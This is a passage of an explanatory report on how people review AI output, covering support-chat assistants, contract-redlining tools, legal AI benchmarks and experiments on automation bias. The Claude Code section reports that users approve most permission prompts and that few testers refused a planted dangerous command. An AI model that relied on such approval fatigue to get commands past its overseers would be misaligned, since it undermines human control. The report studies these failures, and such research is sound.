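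The company gave workers access to the assistant on different dates during 2021. Zhang and Narayandas tested five worker characteristics, including experience and response time, in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, and none reliably predicted who got access first. Everyone had it by the end, so estimates of the long-term effect rest on few comparisons. Customers' messages became more positive when workers had the assistant. The improvement was clear for workers with less than about six months' experience but could have been chance for the rest.

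The benefit also depended on why the customer had written. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the assistant helped workers find out why and suggest an alternative, and the customers' mood improved noticeably. Workers replied faster to repeated complaints about the same problem, such as delivery, but those customers' mood hardly changed. As at Alibaba, the suggestions improved the conversation but did not give the worker a better remedy.

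Customers who had just dealt with an unhelpful chatbot suspected that a very fast reply came from another chatbot, and slower replies improved their mood. A company that has customers talk to a chatbot first may therefore gain nothing from the few seconds that a one-click reply saves.

In a separate study at a meal delivery company, Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* found that AI improved the mood of workers who only answered chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, apparently because the work without AI now compared badly with the chats.

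### Letting the AI answer Taobao's customers

None of these studies compared a worker who receives suggestions with a model that answers alone. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from another Taobao experiment in August 2024. An AI system handled standard requests, less than a tenth of all chats, for 302 randomly chosen workers, while another 345 workers answered everything themselves. The 302 supervised the AI's chats and took over when an algorithm raised an alarm or when they expected a problem. Because the AI's messages reached customers without approval, this is closer to selective automation, although the paper calls it a human in the loop.

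For standard requests, the new arrangement shortened chats by 16.8% and lowered customer ratings by 0.412 points. Customers came back with the same issue within seven days about as often as before. The effect varied with what happened during the chat:

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No clear change |
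| An algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| An algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6 points |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (may be chance) |

When the AI finished alone, it apparently solved the problem as often as a person would have, but customers disliked the experience, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the AI's writing style. Workers who took over from it could fix a technical failure but could seldom improve a customer's mood. They tried less hard after an alarm about a frustrated customer, answering more slowly, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions than in other takeovers.

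The figures for frustrated customers probably exaggerate the damage. The researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start, but they could not know which of those customers would have become angry with an AI. So they compared angry customers with a mixture of angry and calm ones. The overall drop of 0.412 doesn't have this weakness, because it covers all standard requests.

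On requests that the AI could not take, the supervising workers were slightly faster than their colleagues and earned ratings 0.091 points higher. They also switched away from these customers less often, whereas the best workers in the earlier Taobao experiment switched away more often. Handing whole chats to the AI seems to have freed workers' attention in a way that quicker diagnoses did not. Requests that the AI could not take made up 94% of the total, so the small gain on them outweighs the larger loss on standard requests when each is weighted by its share of chats. However, the change in the average rating across all chats was not statistically significant.

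Both Taobao experiments compared AI with unassisted workers, so their results can be compared roughly and indirectly. Access to suggestions shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.042 points. Handing standard requests to AI shortened those chats by 16.8% and lowered their ratings by 0.412 points. Neither changed how often customers returned. On this evidence, automation saves more time but leads to lower ratings than suggestions do. But the experiments covered different requests, workers and AI systems, so a direct test could give a different result.

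### Comparisons that nobody has made

There is an even larger gap in the evidence on how the number of suggestions affects results. The software firm's assistant could show two replies, and Alibaba's showed one diagnosis and one solution, but neither company varied the number. Comparing the two firms doesn't isolate its effect, because a 40-minute software problem in English and an eight-minute refund request in Chinese differ in too many other ways, so the evidence for offering several options still comes from laboratory tasks.

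Nobody graded the replies either. Resolution rates, repeat contacts and ratings are related to errors but can miss some of them, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may never write again. Without grades, nobody can calculate the catch rate or the wrong-change rate from these studies, or tell whether the workers made the models' output more accurate.

The models are also old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, the supplier in Zhang and Narayandas's experiment did not update its model, and Alibaba developed its two systems in 2023 and 2024. Current models contain far more knowledge and write much better, so they might help experienced workers who had little to learn from GPT-3, and customers might no longer mind an AI's style. Their drafts also have fewer errors for a reviewer to find. Some results depend less on the model. Even with a better draft, a worker can't offer a refund that the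 rules forbid, and one who saves ten seconds can still use them to help another customer.

The online shop could make the missing comparison itself. It would randomly assign each complaint to a single draft, an option set or an automatic reply, limiting automatic replies to small sums at first. A supervisor would then grade the outcomes without knowing which method had produced them. The shop would need about 11,000 graded complaints per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1.5%. At one minute per complaint, grading all three groups would take about 550 hours. Detecting a difference between 10% and 5% would require only about 440 complaints per method, so a small shop could identify a bad method within a few months but might never learn which of two good ones is better.

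## Lawyers choosing among proposed contract clauses

Researchers have graded contract drafts, including some by lawyers who used AI, whereas nobody graded the support workers' replies. Contract work also suits a model that proposes several options, because many companies have already written down the terms they want and the alternatives they would accept.

### From the playbook to a redline

That written list is a playbook. For each topic, such as payment dates or liability, it gives a preferred term and one or more acceptable fallbacks. Suppose the online shop wants to rent software that manages its orders, and the supplier sends a contract. A review tool built on a language model would typically work like this:

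1. The tool splits the contract into clauses and matches each one to a topic in the playbook.
2. It compares the clause with the preferred term and flags any departure.
3. For each departure, it writes a redline, a marked change that the reader can accept or reject. It may add fallback wordings from the playbook.
4. The shop's lawyer accepts one of the wordings, edits it, or rejects them all and keeps the supplier's text.
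5. The supplier's lawyer receives the marked contract and does the same.

A lawyer who is given one redline per clause has a single draft to review. Adding fallback clauses beside it lets the lawyer choose among options that really differ, because someone at the lawyer's organization decided on the alternatives in advance.

The fifth step adds a second reader, the supplier's lawyer, who has a strong reason to object to mistakes that hurt the supplier but much less reason to mention ones that hurt the shop. The mistakes that remain after both readings are therefore more likely to hurt the shop.

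### What three liability caps would cost

The supplier's draft caps the total the supplier could owe the shop at three months' fees, with no exceptions. The shop will pay $120,000 a year, so the cap is $30,000. The tool uses an invented playbook to offer three replacements, all of which leave fraud uncapped. The last two columns show how much of a loss the shop would bear, assuming the supplier is legally responsible for all of it and able to pay.

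| Wording | Most the supplier would pay | Shop's share of a $200,000 outage | Shop's share of a $700,000 data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's draft | $30,000 | $170,000 | $670,000 |
| A (preferred) | $240,000, or $1 million for data leaks | $0 | $0 |
| B (first fallback) | $120,000, or $500,000 for data leaks | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| C (second fallback) | $120,000 | $80,000 | $580,000 |

If a leak of this size has a 1% chance of happening each year, C costs the shop an average of $3,800 a year more than B (1% of $380,000), a difference that a lawyer who is thinking about outages might miss. The lawyer could concede C in exchange for a discount of more than $3,800 a year, unless a loss of $580,000 would close the shop. The tool can do the multiplication, but someone at the shop has to supply the probability of a leak and know how large a loss the business could survive.

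Lawyers need the playbook because they often can't tell from the rest of a contract which wording belongs in it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested this by hiding a term in a contract and asking people to predict it. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time and members of the public 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A lawyer who picked clauses from context alone would therefore often pick one that the parties had not chosen, although the paper treats the results as good news about human interpreters.

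### Lawyers, AI tools and lawyers with AI tools

In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project founded by the lawyer Anna Guo, published *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*. According to the legal technology site LawNext, 13 AI tools and a group of in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience worked on 30 drafting tasks contributed by practising lawyers. The tasks ranged from basic clauses to complex commercial arrangements.

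A draft counted as reliable only if it followed the instructions, got every material fact right and applied the correct legal principles and terms. According to HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, two language models judged each draft. Lawyers decided when the models disagreed, and also did spot checks. If both models overlooked the same missing clause, a lawyer would have noticed only if that draft happened to be spot-checked.

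| Who wrote the draft | Reliable first drafts |
|---|---|
| Lawyers alone | 56.7% |
| AI tools alone, on average | 57% |
| Lawyers using AI | 61.5% |
| Best lawyer | 70% |
| Best AI tool (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.3% |

Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* concludes from the first three rows that lawyers using AI did best. The evidence is thin. The researchers assessed 450 drafts, and 13 tools doing 30 tasks each would account for 390 of them, which leaves about 60 by lawyers. The gap between 56.7% and 61.5% is at most three drafts out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. The best tool alone also did better than lawyers using AI, so on these figures, a company that could identify that tool in advance had no clear reason to add a lawyer.

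The earlier formula for review also gives an estimate of how many unreliable drafts the assisted lawyers repaired. Suppose they started from AI drafts of average quality, 43% of which were unreliable, and spoiled none of the reliable ones. Raising reliability from 57% to 61.5% would then mean that they repaired only about one unreliable draft in ten. If they spoiled some reliable drafts, they must have repaired more unreliable ones.

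Lawyers and AI tools made different mistakes. In one task that called for a 10% penalty, a lawyer wrote 9%, while every AI tool copied the figure correctly. Another task required combining a template, a term sheet and emails, with some of the company details in a screenshot. Only the lawyer extracted all of those details, and every AI draft left some out or got some wrong. The tools were from 2025, and current models may well read the screenshot correctly.

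In tasks with a high legal risk, specialised legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of drafts and general-purpose tools in 55%, while the lawyers included none. For example, some of the tools' drafts included a warning that a penalty clause might be unenforceable in New York. The lawyers may have noticed some of these risks without writing them down, but a colleague who received only the draft wouldn't have known. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, compared with seconds for the tools.

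Commercial interests could have influenced this evidence. HumanSignal sells the software that the researchers used for grading, and one of the five researchers is a product executive at Jenni AI. According to Artificial Lawyer, some legal technology companies took part but later withdrew or asked to remain anonymous, which could make the published tools look better than the market as a whole. However, the study found specialised tools no more reliable than general ones, which does not help companies that sell specialised tools. In contrast, LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* ranks the company's product first on all 21 types of contract provision. LegalOn took sensible precautions, such as hiding each review's origin from the AI judge and repeating every comparison in reverse order, but it was still testing its own product.

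### Two trials with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which gives better evidence of what AI adds to a person's work. According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), each of 127 law students did six tasks: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. The researchers randomised which tasks each student did with which tool, then graded the work.

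Students with either tool did better work on four of the six tasks. Neither tool improved quality on the only contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement. One task isn't enough to show that AI doesn't help with contracts, but the result is a reason not to assume that the gains on litigation documents extend to contract work.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that AI tools mostly made students' work clearer, better organised and more professional, but found only mixed evidence that they made it more accurate. The researchers counted 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent AI, in roughly 250 assignments each. Students without AI had about as many as those with Vincent AI. Better organisation without better accuracy has a drawback for reviewers, because a tidy draft gives fewer signs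 that something is wrong.

Both tools also reduced the time students took on five of the six tasks, by 12% to 37%. The journal version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, while the working paper gave a range of 34% to 140%. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reported an earlier trial with GPT-4, found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. The models in all these trials are now well behind the best available.

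A second trial at Minnesota, published in 2026, included a step that resembles redlining. About 100 students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weak memos often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. The students had only 20 minutes to revise, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. The writer of that piece commented on a draft of the study and sells AI training to lawyers.

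This looks like the pattern among support workers, where suggestions seemed to help the weakest and harm the best. It also has a similar weakness, since no group revised without AI and luck in the first grades may explain part of the result. A lawyer with a strong draft could still reduce the risk by asking for separate redlines instead of a rewritten document, because rejecting one bad change is easier than finding it in a new text.

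The two law schools and two law firms, Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan, paid for the first trial. Schwarcz holds a Minnesota professorship named after Fredrikson & Byron. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, gave no money but let the students use their tools for free.

### Law professors as judges of contract answers

A lawyer's review is most useful when the lawyer knows something the model doesn't. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US professors wrote 40 contract law questions of the kind students ask after class, and answered questions their colleagues had written. They then compared professors' answers with AI answers without knowing which was which.

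The professors preferred the AI answer in 75.33% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged AI answers as harmful to a student's learning 3.53% of the time and professors' answers 12.06% of the time. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* explains that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors weren't just rewarding longer answers.

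The professors' results varied widely. According to *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a commentary on the study, the least successful professor won about 3% of comparisons with AI and the most successful won 51%. Judgments flagged one professor's answers as harmful 1% of the time and another's almost 40% of the time, compared with about 3.5% for each of the two AI systems. A company might therefore gain from having one professor check the AI's answers and lose from having another check them, even though both teach the subject.

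The professors answered briefly and mostly without research, as they would in a conversation with a student, whereas a lawyer reviewing a contract can look things up and knows the client. The study shows that professors often wrote worse answers than a model. It doesn't measure how often people catch a model's mistakes, because no one in it corrected an AI answer. Google's NotebookLM, one of the AI systems, had the course's casebook to work from but did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which didn't have it. Similarly, a tool may not review contracts well just because someone has uploaded the playbook.

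### Wrong words and missing clauses

The lawyer who wrote 9% made an error of commission, which anyone, or simple software, can find by comparing the draft with the instructions. An error of omission is harder to notice, because a contract that lacks a needed exception for data leaks reads as smoothly as one that never needed it.

Contract clauses drafted by small models contain many gaps. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four cheap, fast models write clauses of 22 types, with prompts aimed at 34 ways a clause can fail. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four, wrote a clause that capped the supplier's liability at the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Other clauses required "industry-standard security measures" without defining them or setting a deadline for the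 supplier to report a breach.

Each clause received nine scores, from 1 for ready to use to 5 for seriously defective, and the worst score became its overall grade, so good style couldn't make up for a gap. For example, a clause with eight scores of 1 and one score of 4 would average 1.3 but get a grade of 4. Of 8,869 clauses, 23.9% got a 1, 22.9% got a 4, and only seven clauses got a 5.

We can infer little from those percentages about ordinary drafting, because the prompts targeted known weaknesses and stronger models would presumably leave out less. The grades are also uncertain, because three language models assigned them and people reviewed only about a tenth. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had written some of the clauses.

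As with Air Canada's refund rule, differences between the clauses can alert the lawyer to a wrong term that the model included. But if the model misread the term sheet before writing any of the clauses, all three will contain the same wrong penalty.

Comparing options reveals an omission only if at least one of them contains the missing item. Comparing B with C reminds the lawyer that data leaks can have their own cap. Suppose a model leaves out an exception in 30% of its drafts. If the omissions were independent, all three drafts would lack it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Drafts by one model from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the true figure could be much closer to 30%. A shop could improve its chances of catching an omission by requiring the options to differ in their exceptions as well as their amounts.

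### A checklist beside the options

A checklist doesn't depend on what the model happened to write. The shop's lawyer makes it from the playbook before seeing any draft, and the tool must answer every question by citing a clause or stating that it found none. For the order software, with wording B in place, part of it might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the supplier would owe? | $120,000 | 9.1 |
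| Do data leaks have a separate cap? | Yes, $500,000 | 9.2 |
| Does the cap leave out fraud? | Yes | 9.3 |
| Can the shop claim for lost sales? | No | 14.3 |
| Must the supplier carry insurance? | None found | – |

The fourth row changes the earlier calculation in a way the lawyer could have missed by comparing only the three caps. If most of the $200,000 outage loss is lost sales, the shop can recover very little of it under A, B or C, because clause 14.3 rules out that claim before any cap applies.

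LegalOn similarly argues for checking a contract provision by provision instead of in one broad pass, because the problem is often "what it doesn't say". LegalOn sells a product that works this way, but some independent evidence supports the argument. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested a small model for Japanese law on two contract tasks. When the model had to find the risks in a clause on its own, it raised only 24% of the points that lawyers had made in an official commentary. When it had to write a contract from a term sheet that listed what to include, it scored 83%. The two tasks differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the list.

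A model that answers "None found" can be wrong. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on finding clauses of 41 types in 102 real contracts. The rate of wrongly reporting that there was no relevant clause was 7.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.6% for one small open model. But Gemini's scores imply about 1.6 false alarms for every clause it found correctly, compared with about 0.7 for GPT-4.1. Both models are from 2025 and newer ones should do better, but lawyers choosing a tool still have to decide whether they would rather have missed clauses or false alarms.

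Even if "None found" is false, the lawyer can check it by searching the contract for "insurance". This takes about a minute, much less time than rereading everything in the hope of noticing what is missing.

Checklists cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of. A lawyer who sees a column of confident answers may also stop reading the clauses, which is a form of automation bias. Williams warns that legal institutions use checklists and review policies as substitutes for evidence that review works. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

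A supervisor could test with little effort whether lawyers notice missing clauses. The supervisor would take 40 finished contracts, delete one important clause from each, and give the lawyers half of the contracts with a checklist and half without one. The share of deletions they notice measures how well they catch omissions, which an overall acceptance rate doesn't measure. Williams points out that reviewers who accept most drafts unchanged may have a reliable tool or may be lenient.

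### Letting software settle routine terms

Without software, small agreements often aren't negotiated at all. Suppose the shop buys $20,000 worth of packaging a year from one supplier, and negotiating would save it 1.5%, or $300. An employee who costs $60 an hour would use up the saving in five hours. Software can conduct the same negotiation with every small supplier at little extra cost.

The shop would first set limits. It might let the software agree to any discount and to payment within 30 to 60 days, and send every other request to an employee. Even the worst deal the software could make would then be one the shop had already decided it could accept. Ordinary code should enforce the limits, because a deal the software makes can bind the company, and a language model may not always follow written instructions.

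Walmart tested such a system in Canada in 2021, before current language models existed. Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and Johnson describe the pilot in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). A chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart used but did not resell. It could offer them concessions, such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract, in return for better payment terms or a discount. It reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

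Walmart staff co-wrote the article, and the pilot had no comparison group of suppliers who negotiated with a human buyer. A skilled buyer might have saved more than 1.5%, but buyers had no time for most of these suppliers, so the more relevant comparison is with leaving the old terms in place. A person on the supplier's side could still refuse any offer the chatbot made.

Liability caps are less suitable for this treatment. If the software gives away too much on price, the shop can see it on the next invoice, but it may not learn for years that it accepted too low a cap. The shop could still let the software settle on A or B and send C to a lawyer. Half an hour of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour costs $200, and C costs the shop $3,800 a year more than B in expected losses. For a one-year contract, review therefore pays for itself if it prevents a needless concession more than about once in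 19 reviews.

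## Experiments in which people accepted wrong suggestions

A lawyer who reviews liability caps suggested by software can prevent a needless concession only by rejecting the software's wrong suggestions. People often fail to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong or when other evidence contradicts it. A person who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, so the most informative experiments on this bias also measure how people do without any suggestion.

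### Tutors and members of the public judge praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, made this comparison with 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public. Participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a math problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. A short training module had taught them that effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

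Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five formats. One format had no AI, and the other four showed a verdict from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers arranged the messages so that 4 of the 20 verdicts in each AI format were wrong.

The table shows the share of judgments that participants got wrong. In the first row, participants saw no verdicts, so the columns for that row separate the messages GPT-4 had misjudged from those it had judged correctly.

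| Format | Tutors, AI wrong | Public, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Public, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Both groups got more than half of GPT-4's problem messages wrong without help. A wrong verdict on its own raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the public's by about 22.

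The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the public did, but also more of its right ones. When shown only the verdict, tutors were right 70.3% of the time and the public 74.2%, while the AI was right 80% of the time. The tutors caught 34% of the AI's wrong verdicts and wrongly changed 20.6% of its right ones. At those rates, their review would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong more than about 38% of the time.

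The tutors were more sceptical of the AI than the public was, but they were 22 years old on average and, without AI, no more accurate. Their results therefore do not show that expertise makes people worse reviewers.

Participants were more likely to accept a verdict, right or wrong, when it came with written reasons. The reasons also increased the time tutors spent on each message from about 6 seconds to 10, without reliably improving accuracy. A support tool that explains each draft could likewise make employees slower and more trusting without helping them find more errors.

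### When accepting is the easy choice

A person can have good reasons to accept a suggestion even when checking would produce a better answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. Let *P*(AI) be the chance that the AI is right and *P*(person) the chance that the person would be right after working through the case. Let λ be what that work costs the person. Let γ be the person's reward for a right decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Accepting is the better choice for the person if

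*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(person) − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose an employee at the online shop would be right 95% of the time if she checked each case, and the model is right 92% of the time. She values the effort of checking a case at 50 cents, and getting it right rather than wrong at $10. Checking is then worth her effort only if the model is right less than 90% of the time (95% − $0.50/$10), so she accepts its answer. But a wrong decision might cost the shop $240. Using that figure instead of $10 raises the threshold to 94.8%, so the shop would want her to check. Their interests differ because she does the extra work while the shop bears most of the loss.

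Pay and workload can make this conflict worse. If the shop pays her $1 for each complaint she closes, and a check takes as long as closing another complaint, each check costs her $1 and her threshold falls to 85%. Her threshold should also fall when checks are harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its answer is harder to verify.

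The formula assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a language model's accuracy is hard to judge because it states false and true things in the same fluent, confident way. An employee who mistakes good writing for accuracy will overestimate *P*(AI) and check even less.

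### Anchoring and double counting

People can also anchor on a suggestion, starting from it and adjusting too little. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers had chosen questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

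Depending on the experiment, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, and between 1% and 8% with it. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI were right 28% of the time and gave an average confidence rating of 29.6. People who could consult the AI were right 10% of the time, and their average rating was 75.9. People also stopped declining when the answer appeared on the screen without their asking for it.

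Anchoring could explain these results, but people may also have believed the AI. Either explanation is a problem for the "None of these" button, which helps only if employees are willing to reject all the suggested remedies even when several seem plausible.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different mistake, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts they already have. Suppose an employee reads a note in an order record that makes a refund three times as likely to be right as a replacement, a probability of 75%. The model suggests a refund because of the same note. If she counts the suggestion as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, she raises the odds to nine to one and becomes 90% sure, though the suggestion gave her no new information.

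In their mathematical model, people always make this mistake. If a person and the AI have mostly the same evidence, having the AI advise the person is never the best arrangement, and one of them should decide alone. The AI's advice can still help if it has evidence that the person lacks. A shop might therefore benefit more from a model that checks courier records the employee hasn't seen than from one that rereads the customer's message.

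### Approving commands from a coding agent

People also have little reason to stay alert when almost every suggestion is right. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

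A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. They may find a plan easier to judge than a technical command, or disagree with plans more often.

In one test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

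Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison omits how many safe commands the testers and the check would each have blocked. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. A developer might be more careful with a real customer database, but would also see many more than 50 prompts in a week.

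### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

If anchoring were the only reason people accept wrong suggestions, they could protect themselves by deciding before they see one. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with additional support.

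| AI's suggestion | Right answers people started with | Right answers they then dropped | Wrong answers people started with | Wrong answers they then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 203 | 94 | 283 | 19 |
| Right | 1,193 | 62 | 481 | 200 |

When people had already committed to a right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion, they gave up their answer 46% of the time. Overall, the suggestions still raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.5%. The AI's suggestions were right 77.5% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them all.

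The experiment had no group that saw the suggestion first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped. It does show that deciding first is not enough to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions. Having employees choose first also lets a shop see which right answers they abandon after seeing the software's suggestions.

One experiment tested six kinds of support, each with 18 people. One group saw questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. These questions appeared alongside the AI's answer. Similarly, an employee who sees "Refund the lamp. Have you considered the photograph rule?" already has a remedy to accept. The experiment did not test showing only a question, such as "Does this order need a photograph?", which would leave the decision to the employee.

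A display of the AI's confidence did seem to improve accuracy. But each group had few people and this was a third attempt at the same question, so the result is only a reason to test such displays further.

### Paying people to check

Paying people for accuracy can make them less willing to accept AI answers. In one of the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants with access to AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentive, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. People with the same incentive but no AI were right 33% of the time, so the payments only partly offset the harm from bad advice.

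Holstein and colleagues tried paying people directly to check an AI's answers. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer for each photograph and could accept it or move to another screen to choose an answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a 3 pence bonus whenever they had chosen it themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but could get a bonus, of 6 pence, only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

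| Payment | AI answers accepted directly | Right overall | Right where people usually beat the AI | Photographs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but the flat bonus didn't improve accuracy. Some participants admitted choosing to answer for themselves and then giving the AI's answer to collect the bonus. In the flat-bonus group, 45% of answers fit this pattern, compared with 17% in the group with no bonus. These figures overstate the cheating because someone working honestly can reach the same answer as the AI.

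Accuracy looks better with the targeted bonus, especially on photographs where people usually beat the AI. The paper reports the gains as statistically significant, but they are small compared with the differences between individuals. By an ordinary statistical test with 60 people per group, even the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% could be due to chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave fewer right answers in five minutes, about 15.4 compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus.

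The formula suggests that a shop should pay employees for finding errors, not for disagreeing with the model. A supervisor could plant known mistakes, as in the test with deleted contract clauses, and reward employees who correct them. Employees couldn't earn that reward by retyping the model's answer, but they might start rejecting good drafts unless the shop also counted those rejections as mistakes.

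### Advice from one, three or five AIs

Another possible remedy is to ask several models. If each model is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. But models that learned from the same data tend to share errors, and people don't simply go with the majority.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered each question, saw the advice, then answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, and people's first answers were right 64% of the time.

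With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no reliable difference. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs strongly affected what people did. The next table covers cases in which a participant's first answer was right and most of the three AIs were wrong.

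| Task | Kept the right answer when all three AIs disagreed with it | Kept it when one AI agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to abandon a wrong one when the majority was right. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy on any task, perhaps because people found the disagreement confusing.

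The AIs were simple prediction programs trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The result may not apply to advice from separate language models, but it is another reason to avoid offering near-duplicate options, since three similar refund drafts can look like agreement among three advisers. If a shop uses a second model, the shop could show the employee only where the two models disagree about the remedy and which fact would settle the disagreement.

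### Trained staff and newer models

Many of these participants were online workers with no experience of the task, but trained professionals also accept wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

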